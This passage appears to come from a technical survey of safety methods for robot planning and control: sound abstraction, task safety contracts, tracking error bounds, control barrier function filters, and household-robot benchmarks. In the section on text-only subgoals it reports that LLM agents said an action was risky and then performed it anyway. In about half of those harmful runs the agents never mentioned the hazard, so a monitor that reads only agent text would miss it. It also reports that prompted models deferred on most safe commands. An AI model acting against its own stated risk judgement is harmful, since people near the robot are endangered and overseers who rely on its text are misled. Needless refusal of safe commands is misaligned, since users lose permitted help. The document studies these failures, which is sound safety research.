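| Reaching a goal | If L contains a goal state, some refinement reaches the goal | If U contains no goal state, no refinement does |
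| Avoiding unsafe end states | If L contains an unsafe state, some refinement ends there | If U contains no unsafe state, every refinement ends safely |

A planner seeking a goal can commit to a plan as soon as L contains a goal state. A safety check has to use U, and an overly large U causes false alarms because it may contain unsafe states that the plan can't reach.

Software verification deals with the same problem. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) describes counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which starts from an abstract model that allows at least everything the real system can do. Any property that holds on every path in that model also holds on every path in the real system. If the model contains a violation, the verifier checks whether the real system can reproduce it. If not, the verifier adds just enough detail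 to the model to exclude that violation and tries again.

Angelic descriptions contain only the states in which a step *ends*, so they can miss a danger that arises during the step. All three routes for the pot of soup end with the pot on the table, and neither L nor U includes the moment when the robot passes the child.

A different definition of a step can close this gap. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (Vega-Brown and Roy, 2018) defines a navigation step by the region the path must stay in and the region where it must end. Every refinement of "carry the pot to the table without leaving the strip along the wall" then avoids the child, as long as the child stays out of the strip.

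Vega-Brown and Roy designed their method to find good plans quickly, and it found near-optimal motion plans in problems with 10^13 states. It gives each step a lower and an upper bound on cost. The upper bound applies to the lowest-cost path from the worst starting point, so an executor that takes a worse path can exceed it. If the cost measured danger to the child, a low upper bound would show that a safe route exists from every starting point, but not that the robot takes it.

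### Refining steps one at a time

Banihashemi and colleagues prove when a planner can refine each step separately. They use the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. Their framework links a high-level description D_h to a low-level description D_l through a mapping m, which assigns a program of low-level actions to each high-level action and a low-level condition to each high-level fact. In their example of a van delivering a parcel, the action "deliver" maps to unloading the parcel and then getting a signature, and the fact "delivered" maps to "unloaded and signed for".

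A high-level world matches a low-level one if they agree on all high-level facts at the start and after every high-level action, and if each high-level action is possible exactly when its program can run to completion. D_h is a *sound abstraction* of D_l if every world that fits D_l has a matching world that fits D_h.

The main theorem is that if D_h entails that a sequence of high-level actions is executable and that φ holds afterwards, then D_l entails that some refinement of the sequence is executable and that m(φ) holds afterwards. A corollary is that the planner can refine the actions one by one without ever backtracking, because whichever refinement it picks for one action, a refinement will exist for the next.

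In the parcel example, the van takes route A from the warehouse to a junction, takes route C from there to a café, and then delivers. Refining each action in turn gives four stretches of road, the unloading and the signature. Priority parcels may not travel by route B. The high-level description does not specify whether this parcel has priority, but the low-level description marks it as express, which counts as priority. The high-level description therefore allows a plan that uses route B, even though no sequence of roads can carry it out.

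The theorem still holds, because it covers only plans that D_h *proves* to be executable, and D_h cannot prove this one. Likewise, the theorem might provide a guarantee for a safety checker that approves a plan only after proving it safe, but it provides none for a checker that approves a plan because it cannot find a violation.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every action has a definite outcome, and any freedom in choosing a refinement belongs to the agent.
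- The agent completes the program for one high-level action before starting the next.
- The precondition of each high-level action, translated by m, holds exactly when the action's program can run to completion. This must be true after any sequence of refined actions.
- The translated effects of each high-level action are correct.

The planner also needs complete information about the low level to write out one concrete plan in advance. Otherwise a refinement still exists, but which one works may depend on facts the planner lacks.

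The assumption about preconditions is hard for robots to meet. If the high-level precondition for picking up the pot is "pot is reachable", it must be true exactly when a collision-free grasp exists. Establishing that takes much of the geometric work the abstraction was supposed to avoid.

Sound abstraction also guarantees that every completed refinement of a plan ends with the same high-level facts. If the burner is off after one completed refinement of "finish cooking", it is off after every other completed one. This guarantee does not cover what happens during a step, runs that stop halfway, or facts that the high-level vocabulary cannot express.

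An engineer can represent the child in this framework by adding the high-level fact "pot has passed the child", which stays true once it becomes true. The three routes then end with different high-level facts, so the abstraction is no longer sound. Banihashemi and colleagues suggest repairing such a mismatch by either using coarser facts or splitting the action. Coarser facts would remove the child from the description again. If the action is split into "carry the pot along the wall" and "carry the pot past the child", a check on the abstract plan can forbid the second.

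Banihashemi and colleagues summarise related work in which they wrote constraints in the high-level language and built a supervisor that enforces them while leaving the agent as much freedom as possible. Refining this supervisor's actions piece by piece can then produce one for the low-level agent.

Someone still has to show that an abstraction is sound, and tools for this are at an early stage. Banihashemi and colleagues report that one automated system could do this in reasonable time for medium-sized planning problems with finitely many states. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to compute an abstraction directly from the low-level description and the mapping, but only for a restricted class of programs.

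### When the environment also chooses

Most real robots don't fit the assumption that actions have definite outcomes, since a grasp may slip or a person may walk into the room. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) extends the framework by dividing each action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction.

In their example, a driver's tyre may go flat on any stretch of road, and only some stops have spares. The short route works if the tyre holds as far as the first stop, which has no spare. Taking that route is a *weak* plan, meaning that it succeeds under some outcomes but not all. A *strong* plan succeeds whatever happens, and here it follows a longer route through stops with spares.

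A weak high-level plan guarantees only a weak low-level one. For a strong plan to carry over, the high-level and low-level worlds must match, and the agent must be able to complete every high-level action at the low level, whatever the environment does. This may require a strategy, such as adjusting its grip if a pot starts to slip. A stricter condition requires *every* execution of the action's program to finish. A "dumb executor" is then enough, because no choice it makes can leave the action unfinished.

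The two conditions differ much as "some refinement" differs from "every refinement", but both concern finishing the action, so an executor that always finishes can still take the pot past the child. If safety becomes part of the goal, for example by requiring the fact "pot has passed the child" to be false, a strong plan must avoid that outcome however the environment reacts. This guarantee covers only the reactions in the model, so a strong plan can still be unsafe if nobody modelled the child standing up and walking into the strip.

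### What robots do when refinement fails

Real hierarchies rarely have the downward refinement property, so task-and-motion planners must handle abstract plans that no motion can carry out. Usually the planner tries other values for details the plan left open, such as the grasp. If none works, it looks for a different sequence of steps, as with the kettle that occupied the burner. Vega-Brown and Roy describe systems that search over high-level plans and call motion planners as subroutines, so that geometric failures guide the choice of steps.

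Backtracking of this kind is harmless if it finishes before the robot moves and any safety check runs on the final plan. If a chair blocks the approved route along the wall and the planner substitutes a route across the middle of the room, the earlier approval does not apply to the new route.

Some planners postpone the details until the robot is acting. Vega-Brown and Roy cite a 2011 design by Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez that makes low-level decisions arbitrarily and relies on the robot's ability to reverse its actions. If the robot puts a box in the wrong place, it can pick it up again and continue towards its goal. But many safety violations can't be reversed, such as a robot causing a burn or a software agent sending an email it shouldn't have.

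A failed search is also only weak evidence that no motion exists. Many motion planners sample positions at random and are guaranteed to find an existing path only as the number of samples grows without limit. A planner that stops after a few seconds may miss a narrow but usable path and abandon a good abstract plan. For the same reason, finding that a hundred sampled refinements of "carry the pot to the table" are safe does not show that the rest are.

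### Facts that the abstraction dropped

All these guarantees hold only with respect to the facts that the abstraction keeps. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot emptying a dishwasher. The robot's model tracks the position of each dish on a grid but omits the exact shapes of the dishes, the racks and the arm. The best plan in this model may include picking up a plate when a spatula blocks every path to it. Better sensors and motors would not help, because the model cannot represent that the spatula is in the way.

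Srivastava and colleagues raise two objections to fixing this by adding uncertainty to the model, so that a pickup can fail. First, a designer has to reason about the detailed motions that the abstraction left out to work out which failures are possible. Second, because the model omits the arm's path and speed, it would have to allow for broken dishes scattered in any pattern across the kitchen every time the arm moves. A safety check based on such a model would reject almost every plan.

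Dropping a fact from the abstraction can also make an action's effect depend on history. In another of the paper's examples, a robot picks up a block and places it elsewhere, but the abstraction leaves out whether the gripper is holding the block. The abstract state is then not enough to predict the result of "place block", which moves the block if the robot picked it up earlier and does nothing otherwise.

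Srivastava and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the abstraction keeps every fact that appears in a precondition, including the conditions under which an action has a particular effect. This requirement ensures that the model predicts the effects of actions correctly, but it does not make the abstraction keep facts that matter only for safety. For example, a robot can carry a pot past a child as easily as past a chair, so the distance to the child is not a precondition of any action, and an abstraction that omits the child can still meet the requirement.

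The same analysis applies to abstractions that a neural network learns from data, because the definitions cover any function that assigns each detailed state to an abstract one. In a learned abstraction, however, training rather than a designer determines which facts are dropped. If training rewards only task completion, and the distance between the pot and the child never affected whether a task succeeded, the network is likely to map "pot near the child" and "pot far from the child" to the same abstract state. A constraint on that distance then has to be enforced at a level that still includes the coordinates.

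## What do constraints on subgoals add?

A constraint on subgoals can restrict which intermediate states the agent may aim for. For example, a household might forbid any subgoal that leaves a hot pot within 30 centimetres of the counter's edge. A constraint can also be a contract, which specifies what must be true when a step starts, while it runs and when it ends. A rule about intermediate states needs only a test of one proposed state, whereas a contract also covers what happens on the way there.

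### A contract for heating a pot

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which writes contracts for household robots. A language model first looks for hazards in the user's command, the surroundings and what the robot knows about the person it is serving. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template from a human-written library based on the ISO safety standard for personal care robots. Fixed rules then reject the command if it carries a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and defer to the user if critical information is missing or no template fits. Otherwise they accept it, and SafeGate fills in the templates with the objects in the scene to produce the contract.

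A SafeGate contract has three parts. Suppose a plan consists of actions a_1 to a_L and produces states s_0 to s_L.

- An *invariant* must hold in every state s_i.
- A *guard* applies to one type of action. If a_i is of that type, the guard must hold in s_{i−1}, the state just before it.
- An *abort condition* describes a danger and must be false in every state.

Before the robot moves, a program simulates the plan on symbolic states and checks the guards, invariants, and abort conditions. During execution, a monitor checks guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions before and after. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects all later actions.

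A contract for "heat the pot" might look like the one below. Three of its conditions are among the safety principles in *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen et al., 2025), a safety benchmark for household robots: no flammable material nearby, no pot full to the brim, and heat off after use.

| Part | Condition for "heat the pot" | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard on "turn on burner" | The pot is on the burner and contains water, but is not full to the brim. Nothing flammable is nearby. | before the burner comes on |
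| Invariant | If the burner is on, the pot contains water. | after each action |
| Abort condition | There is smoke, or a child is within reach of the stove. | before and after each action |
| Exit guarantee | The burner is off and the pot is on the stove. | when the step ends |

SafeGate's contracts have no exit guarantee, but the next step may depend on one. Two contracts fit together if the exit guarantee of one step implies the entry condition of the next. If "carry the pot to the table" requires the soup to have cooled, and "heat the pot" guarantees only that the burner is off, the plan needs a waiting step between them.

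The example also shows two problems with SafeGate's monitor. If heating is a single action that lasts twenty minutes, a monitor that checks only between actions will not detect the pot boiling dry after twelve. And a robot that halts and then rejects every further action can't turn off the burner. For this step, the abort condition should trigger a safe ending, such as switching off the heat.

### What the test of SafeGate measured

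Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with SELP, RoboGuard and two prompted language models on 230 commands for manipulation, navigation and assistance. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o.

| | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 12.0% | 0% |

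The prompted models accepted no unsafe commands, but GPT-4o deferred on 48.2% of safe ones and Gemini on 79.5%. The comparison with SELP is less informative, because SELP is designed only to plan commands correctly, on the assumption that they are safe.

SafeGate did worse on ambiguous commands, such as a request to bring someone a bottle with unknown contents. It deferred on 28.3% of these, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o, and decided the rest without asking.

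More importantly, the test covered only the decision to accept a command and did not involve the contracts. Obi and colleagues tried the contracts on a physical robot but report only qualitative results. They also ran 30 simulated scenarios, of which SafeGate blocked all and RoboGuard authorised 28. But every scenario was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. These results support using SafeGate to screen commands, but they don't measure how much its contracts reduce harm during execution.

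### How far the robot can stray from its path

A contract might require a robot to keep half a metre away from a child. The motion planner can check its path against that rule, but the robot won't follow the path exactly. Planners often use a simplified model of the robot so they can replan quickly, and wind or momentum pushes the real robot off course.

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates how far a robot can stray from its planned path. It treats the problem as a chase in which a detailed model of the robot pursues a point moving along the path. To find the worst case, it assumes that the point always moves, and the wind always blows, in the direction that most widens the gap between the robot and the point.

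Let r be the robot's state relative to the point, and ℓ(r) the distance between them. The worst distance that can ever arise from r, if the robot steers as well as possible, is

V(r) = sup over the point's moves and the wind, inf over the robot's controls, of max over t of ℓ(r_t).

The smallest value of V is the tracking error bound, ε. If the robot starts close enough to the point and uses the right controller, it stays within ε of the point. A planned path that stays more than ε away from every obstacle is therefore safe for the real robot. The software enlarges every obstacle by ε and lets the planner treat the robot as a point. The robot can use any controller until its tracking error approaches ε, when a precomputed safety controller takes over.

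In Herbert and colleagues' example, the planned point moves at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and the wind adds at most 0.1 metres per second. The bound for their simulated quadrotor is 0.81 metres in each direction. Suppose the quadrotor has to fly between two shelves 2 metres apart. Enlarging both shelves by the bound leaves the planner a gap of 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38 metres. If the shelves are 1.5 metres apart, the gap closes and the planner has to find another route. A real quadrotor would also need an allowance for its width.

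The sensors also have to detect obstacles from far enough away. Herbert and colleagues set the minimum range at twice the bound plus the planner's largest step. With a control update every 0.1 seconds, the minimum is 1.62 metres plus 0.05 metres, or 1.67 metres. Their simulated sensor had a range of 2 metres.

The bound links the levels in a way that the existence of a safe refinement does not, because it covers every motion the tracking controller can produce, at every moment and not only at the end. But the whole planned path, not just the subgoals along it, has to avoid the enlarged obstacles.

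### What breaks the bound

The bound fails when conditions are worse than the model assumes, such as when a gust exceeds 0.1 metres per second, a heavy load slows the robot's response, or the planner moves the point too fast. The method also assumes perfect sensing, according to a later paper, *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021). If the sensors place a shelf 20 centimetres from its true position, the enlarged shelf is also in the wrong place.

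The 2017 version of FaSTrack covers only stationary obstacles, so it doesn't account for a child who walks into the margin after the planner has chosen the path. Later hardware tests used FaSTrack around moving pedestrians, but a guarantee there also depends on how well the system predicts where people will go.

Sometimes no fixed bound exists, because the robot can't keep up with the point however well it steers, so the margin must grow with time. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, a quadrotor reached its goal in 13.4 seconds with a growing margin and in 14.6 seconds with a constant one.

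Worst-case bounds tend to be larger than the errors that occur. In the same simulation, the position error stayed below 0.45 metres, while the bound was never less than 1.11 metres. An engineer could pick a smaller margin by trial and error, but without a guarantee that the error would stay within it. And if the planner already allows for wind, adding the tracking margin makes the robot more cautious than necessary.

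### Safe subgoals joined by an unsafe path

A motion can be unsafe even if it starts and ends safely, as with the robot that carries soup past a child. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with learned robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into joint commands. In 40 of its 97 simulated tasks, the danger arises during the motion. For example, the robot has to move a dumbbell without carrying it too close to a pair of glasses, or put an apple in a bin without knocking over a stack of cans.

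Four policies completed 34.8% of their runs on these 40 tasks, and about half of the completed runs broke the safety rule. Checking only whether the object reached its destination would have passed every completed run. The policies had no built-in safety checks, so the result indicates how many violations a path check would need to catch, but not how well it would work.

Placing subgoals closer together limits how far the robot can stray between them. Suppose a robot moves at no more than v metres per second and has T seconds to get from one subgoal to the next. At every moment it is within vT/2 metres of one of them. If both subgoals are further than that from a stationary hazard, the robot can't touch the hazard, whichever path it takes. At 0.5 metres per second with four seconds between subgoals, the required distance is one metre. That may be practical in a warehouse, but few kitchens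 have a metre of free space around every hazard. In kitchens without that space, the system has to check the path itself, or filter the motor commands with a technique such as control barrier functions.

### Subgoals that the robot cannot reach safely

A subgoal may be a harmless state that the agent has no safe way to reach. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of closing a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. A closed microwave is safe, but the robot can't close it without hitting the cat.

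In other cases a safe route exists but needs an additional subgoal. In one SafeStage task, the robot has to move a coffee can that is supporting a bottle onto a plate. The robot must set the bottle down somewhere else before touching the can, or the bottle will fall. SafeStage has 27 tasks with hazards of this kind in the starting scene, and each of the four policies broke the safety rule in 88% to 96% of its runs.

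A check on subgoals should therefore test whether the agent can reach the state safely from where it is now, as well as whether the state itself is safe. In temporal logic, at least one available path must satisfy *safe* U *subgoal*, meaning that the robot stays safe until it reaches the subgoal. The result can change from minute to minute; for example, the robot may close the microwave once the cat has left.

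Checking whether a subgoal can be reached safely usually requires a motion planner, which may be too cautious. With a tracking error bound of 0.81 metres, a subgoal behind the 1.5-metre gap counts as unreachable, even if the quadrotor would almost always get through. Finding a safe path justifies choosing the subgoal, but a contract or a tracking bound is still needed to keep the robot on that path.

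### Hazards that disappear before the end

Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate, and the plate turns out to be dirty. If the robot puts the apple down and then wipes the plate, the apple still ends up on a clean plate, so an inspection at the end would not reveal that the steps were done in the wrong order.

IS-Bench is designed to catch such cases. It contains 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks, and ties each safety condition to a risky action. The condition must hold before the action in 24.2% of the risks, as with cleaning the plate before the apple touches it, and after the action in the other 75.8%, as with turning off the stove after using it. The agent receives images from several cameras and picks one of 18 skills at a time, such as "open", "wipe" or "place on top".

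Lu and colleagues tested each model with a general reminder to consider safety, with an instruction to list the risks before planning, and with the exact safety conditions. The last two columns below give the share of conditions the agent met, out of those its actions triggered.

| | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Conditions met before a risky action | Conditions met after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
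| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o, lists risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o, given the conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% | 89.0% |

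With only a general reminder, both models usually remembered to clean up after a risky action but rarely prepared for one. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out what it needs to do afterward from its list of past actions. For example, if it turned on a stove, it needs to turn it off. To prepare for a risk, the agent has to notice something in the images, such as a stain or an oil bottle next to the burner.

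Both models did far better when they were given the conditions, so their main difficulty was in recognising the hazard rather than planning around it. This supports supplying conditions from outside the planner, as a contract does. However, a real robot would not have the conditions that the benchmark provides, and its contracts would be only as complete as its template library.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks in which the danger comes from one object supporting, containing or being close to another. GPT-5.4 completed 73% of these tasks, but only 40% safely. On comparison tasks without such relations, it completed 93%, and 65% safely.

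Both benchmarks treat a skill such as "place on top" as a single action. They can detect that the robot put the apple down too early, but not that its arm knocked over a glass on the way.

### When subgoals exist only as text

A language-model agent's only subgoals may be the sentences it writes, such as "customer identified, now checking eligibility". Another program can check these sentences before the agent continues, but a sentence can be false, and the agent's next action may not follow from it.

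Chang and colleagues found a clear example of the second problem in the microwave scene. When asked about the risk, GPT-6 Astra answered that closing the door near the cat was dangerous. When it controlled the robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it anyway. This pattern was common across their 91 hazardous scenes. Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky when asked, but only two refused in more than 70% of runs when controlling the robot. Chang and colleagues set the models' reasoning to low where they could, so more reasoning might narrow the gap.

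In about half of the harmful runs, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard, so a program that read only the agent's text would have found nothing to flag. The agents also wrote their short explanations after choosing their actions, so those explanations are a poor place for a check.

Adding the constraint to the instruction does not ensure that the agent follows it either. When Luo and colleagues described the specific hazard and the required precaution to their four policies, the share of runs that were both successful and safe fell from 9.8% to 5.9%, and violations during motion rose from 67.9% to 77.9%. The large models in IS-Bench benefited from written conditions, but GPT-4o still completed some tasks unsafely.

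A separate judge avoids relying on the planner to check its own plans. *EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to judge from an image of the scene whether a proposed action is dangerous there. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is dangerous, but moving the power strip is fine. Such a judge can catch hazards that the planner's text omits. However, the checkpoint is binding only if the judge's verdict can stop the action, and a single image shows little about what happened earlier or what the robot's arm will pass on the way.

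To make a checkpoint binding, an engineer must first express the subgoal as a condition that a program can test. IS-Bench does this by storing each safety condition as both an English sentence and a formal predicate, such as "stove not switched on". The program must then check the condition against sensors or records instead of the agent's own account. For the refund agent, "customer identified" should become true when a lookup returns a matching customer, not when the model writes that it has identified one.

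Finally, the program that executes actions must refuse to continue until the condition is true. The shop could make `issue_refund` unavailable until its records contain a successful eligibility check for that order. Attaching this guard to the action is safer than attaching it to the name of a subgoal, because an agent can skip, rename or merge subgoals that exist only in its text. A guard on `issue_refund` applies whatever the agent calls the step, and even if the agent never states a subgoal.

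## What can a filter on motor commands guarantee, and where does it fail?

Motor commands are the last actions in a robot that software can check. A safety filter checks every command the same way, whether it comes from a planner, a learned policy or a person with a joystick. For some filters, control theorists can prove that the robot stays out of a forbidden set of states at every moment.

### A set the robot can always stay inside

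A robot moving fast towards a wall ten centimetres away has not hit anything yet, but no command can stop it in time. A filter therefore has to keep the robot in a safe set, which contains only states where nothing has gone wrong so far and where some command will keep the robot in the set.

A control barrier function describes such a set with a single number, h(x), which depends on the robot's state x. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The definition used by Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, requires every state in the set to have at least one command u for which

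dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary. A robot that starts inside the set and always satisfies the condition never leaves it.

The filter receives a proposed command and looks for the command closest to it that satisfies the condition:

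minimise |u − u_proposed|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If the proposed command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. In most robot models the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so computing the filter's output is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. The filter doesn't need access to the internals of the controller that proposes the command. In *VLSA* (2025), for example, such a filter corrects the arm movements that a learned policy proposes. It represents the gripper and the relevant obstacles as ellipsoids and keeps the gripper away from the obstacles.

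### A cart approaching a person

Suppose a cart is moving towards a person at speed v, the gap between them is d, and the cart can brake at up to a = 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), so a natural choice is

h = d − v²/(2a),

the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. Let u be the braking. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed falls at rate u, so dh/dt = −v + vu/a. With the simplest choice of α, the condition is dh/dt ≥ −h, which rearranges to

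u ≥ a(1 − h/v).

At 2 m/s and 1.2 metres, the stopping distance is 1 metre and h is 0.2. The filter requires braking of at least 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 m/s², so it raises a proposed 0.5 m/s² to 1.8 and leaves a proposed 1.9 unchanged.

The table compares this with a check that only asks whether d is still positive, for a cart travelling at 2 m/s.

| Gap d | h | Braking the filter requires | Check that d > 0 |
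|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.0 | none | pass |
| 2.0 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s² | pass |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 | 1.8 m/s² | pass |
| 1.0 m | 0 | 2.0 m/s² | pass |
| 0.5 m | −0.5 | too late: full braking still ends in a collision at 1.4 m/s | pass |

The distance check fails only at the moment of contact, when it is too late to brake. Using h = d in the barrier condition doesn't help either, because the rate of change of d is −v, which doesn't include the braking command.

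The formula for h includes the braking limit a, so the required braking never exceeds a as long as h is at least zero, and the cart can always comply. The condition still allows the gap to shrink towards zero as the cart slows almost to a stop, so an engineer would measure d from a margin around the person.

The steepness of α determines how early the filter acts. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep α as less restrictive but more short-sighted. With the condition dh/dt ≥ −5h, the cart can hold 2 m/s until the gap is 1.4 metres instead of 3. At 1.2 metres it has to brake at only 1.0 m/s², but it has to brake harder later.

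### Computing the set by reachability

For the cart, a line of algebra gives the safe set. For a robot arm or a drone in wind, finding a valid h is much harder. The other main approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, computes the set from a model of the robot and a description of failure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, summarise it as follows. Let ℓ(s) be negative in every failure state s. The value of a state is the worst ℓ that the robot will ever encounter from there if it does its best to stay safe. It satisfies

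V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}.

Failure is inevitable from exactly the states where V < 0. If ℓ is the gap d, the cart's best policy is to brake fully, which makes its smallest future gap d − v²/(2a), so V equals h.

A filter can use V as a switch, passing on the proposed commands until V is almost zero and then handing control to the safest policy. The cart would keep moving at 2 m/s until the gap was about 1 metre and then brake at the full 2 m/s². The barrier condition spreads the same stop over a longer distance.

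Classical reachability methods need a known model and a state with few dimensions. Neural networks can approximate the value function V for larger problems, but errors in the approximation can invalidate the guarantee.

Forward reachability computes everywhere the robot could go under a given plan. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot that a language model steers. The software uses recorded motions to compute sets that contain every position the robot could reach over the next few steps. If a set touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the plan, and if it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan. The safety guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, that the robot senses them all instantly, and that it can brake to a stop within a known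 number of steps.

### What the guarantee assumes

Filters based on barrier functions need similar assumptions. The cart at 2 m/s and 1.2 metres shows how little it takes to break them:

- *The model is correct.* The formula for h treats the person as standing still. An emergency stop takes one second, so someone walking towards the cart at 0.5 m/s uses up another half metre. The cart then needs 1.5 metres.
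- *The sensors are accurate and current.* If the distance reading is 0.15 seconds old, the real gap is 0.9 metres, and the cart needs 1.
- *The actuators are strong enough.* On a wet floor that allows braking of only 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 1.33 metres.
- *The unsafe set is the right one.* If the cart carries a tray that sticks out in front, h measures the wrong gap.

In each case the filter solves its equation correctly and the cart still hits the person. The proofs also assume continuous time, but a real filter holds each command until its next update. At 50 updates a second, the cart travels 4 centimetres between updates.

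Choi and colleagues show that a filter can keep h positive forever while a state variable that h leaves out grows without limit, even if that variable would have stayed bounded without the filter. They give conditions that rule this out, and recommend that engineers check these conditions for each barrier function and stabilise the remaining variables at the same time.

### Dangers that the geometry does not show

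A filter against collisions allows a robot to carry a cup of water over a laptop, because nothing collides. It can also allow a robot to hand someone a knife blade first. These motions are dangerous because of what the objects are and how people use them, which positions and speeds don't show. A check on the abstract plan could block the task, but it would also stop the robot from carrying the cup around the laptop.

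*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply the missing knowledge and turns the model's answers into barrier functions. The robot builds a map of labelled objects around it from camera images. If it is holding a cup of water, the system asks GPT-4o, for each object, whether holding the cup above, under or around the object would be unsafe, whether the robot should be careful near it, and whether the robot may tilt the cup. For a laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

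Each answer changes the filter in a different way:

- *Above.* The software copies the laptop's measured points upwards to beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth shape around them all. The barrier function is zero on the surface of that shape and positive outside it, so the gripper has to stay out of the whole column of air.
- *Caution.* The software makes α flatter near the laptop, for example h²/4 instead of h², and the gripper approaches the column more slowly.
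- *Constrained rotation.* The filter adds a penalty for tilting to the quantity it minimises.

The filter can still tilt the cup if the other constraints require it, because a penalty is not a hard limit. Brunke and colleagues chose a penalty to make it more likely that some command would satisfy all the constraints. In one scene, the median rotation speed with the cup was 75% lower than with a dry sponge.

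In the main test, a person steered the arm through each scene five times per object. The table shows the average share of time the arm was breaking a constraint.

| Scene and object held | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
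| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but made almost no difference for the candle. The zeros in the last column show that the filter enforced its constraints, but the language model had written them. On a separate set of more than 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. Most of its errors were therefore extra constraints, which make the robot take a detour and are less harmful than a missing constraint, which could ruin a laptop. However, Brunke and colleagues adjusted their prompt until it did well enough on their validation data, so accuracy in an unfamiliar home may be lower.

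The knife handover is harder to constrain than the cup task. Keeping the knife out of a zone around the person would make the handover impossible. The rotation penalty favours the orientation the gripper had when it picked the object up, which keeps a cup upright but does not turn a knife's handle towards the person. A constraint for handovers would need the position of the person's hand and the direction of the blade.

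Later systems accept constraints that users state in their own words. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a language model translates instructions to a mobile robot into fields for the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. The robot satisfies "Be quiet around the bed", for example, if it is either far enough from the bed or moving slowly enough. The filter then samples possible motions over a short horizon and picks a safe one. Feng and colleagues state that this does not formally guarantee safety, because the horizon is finite and the sampling may miss a safe motion.

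Tabbara and colleagues train one neural network to estimate V for any constraint given as text, such as "avoid the milk box". When the arm had to move a block past several objects, it hit a forbidden object in 76% of runs without the filter and 46% with it, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the average share of dirt wiped away fell from 62% to 6%. The filter does respond to the words of the constraint. In a separate test of the block task, the arm touched an object that the constraint didn't mention in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. But the filter is far from guaranteeing that the arm avoids forbidden objects. Even with exact object positions in place of camera images, the arm hit one in nearly half the runs of both tasks.

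To train such a network, someone has to label which states count as failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could do this, using 500 images, half of which showed a violation. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the best overall of the eleven models tested, recognised 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the violations. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8% of the violations. A filter built on these models' labels would miss almost half the failures. The test did not include any GPT-6 models, which may do better.

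### A robot that is safe and stuck

Suppose a robot is heading for a table directly behind a pillar. The controller commands it to drive straight ahead, and the filter removes the part of the command that would make it hit the pillar. If nothing is left of the command, the robot stops and stays there. Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium.

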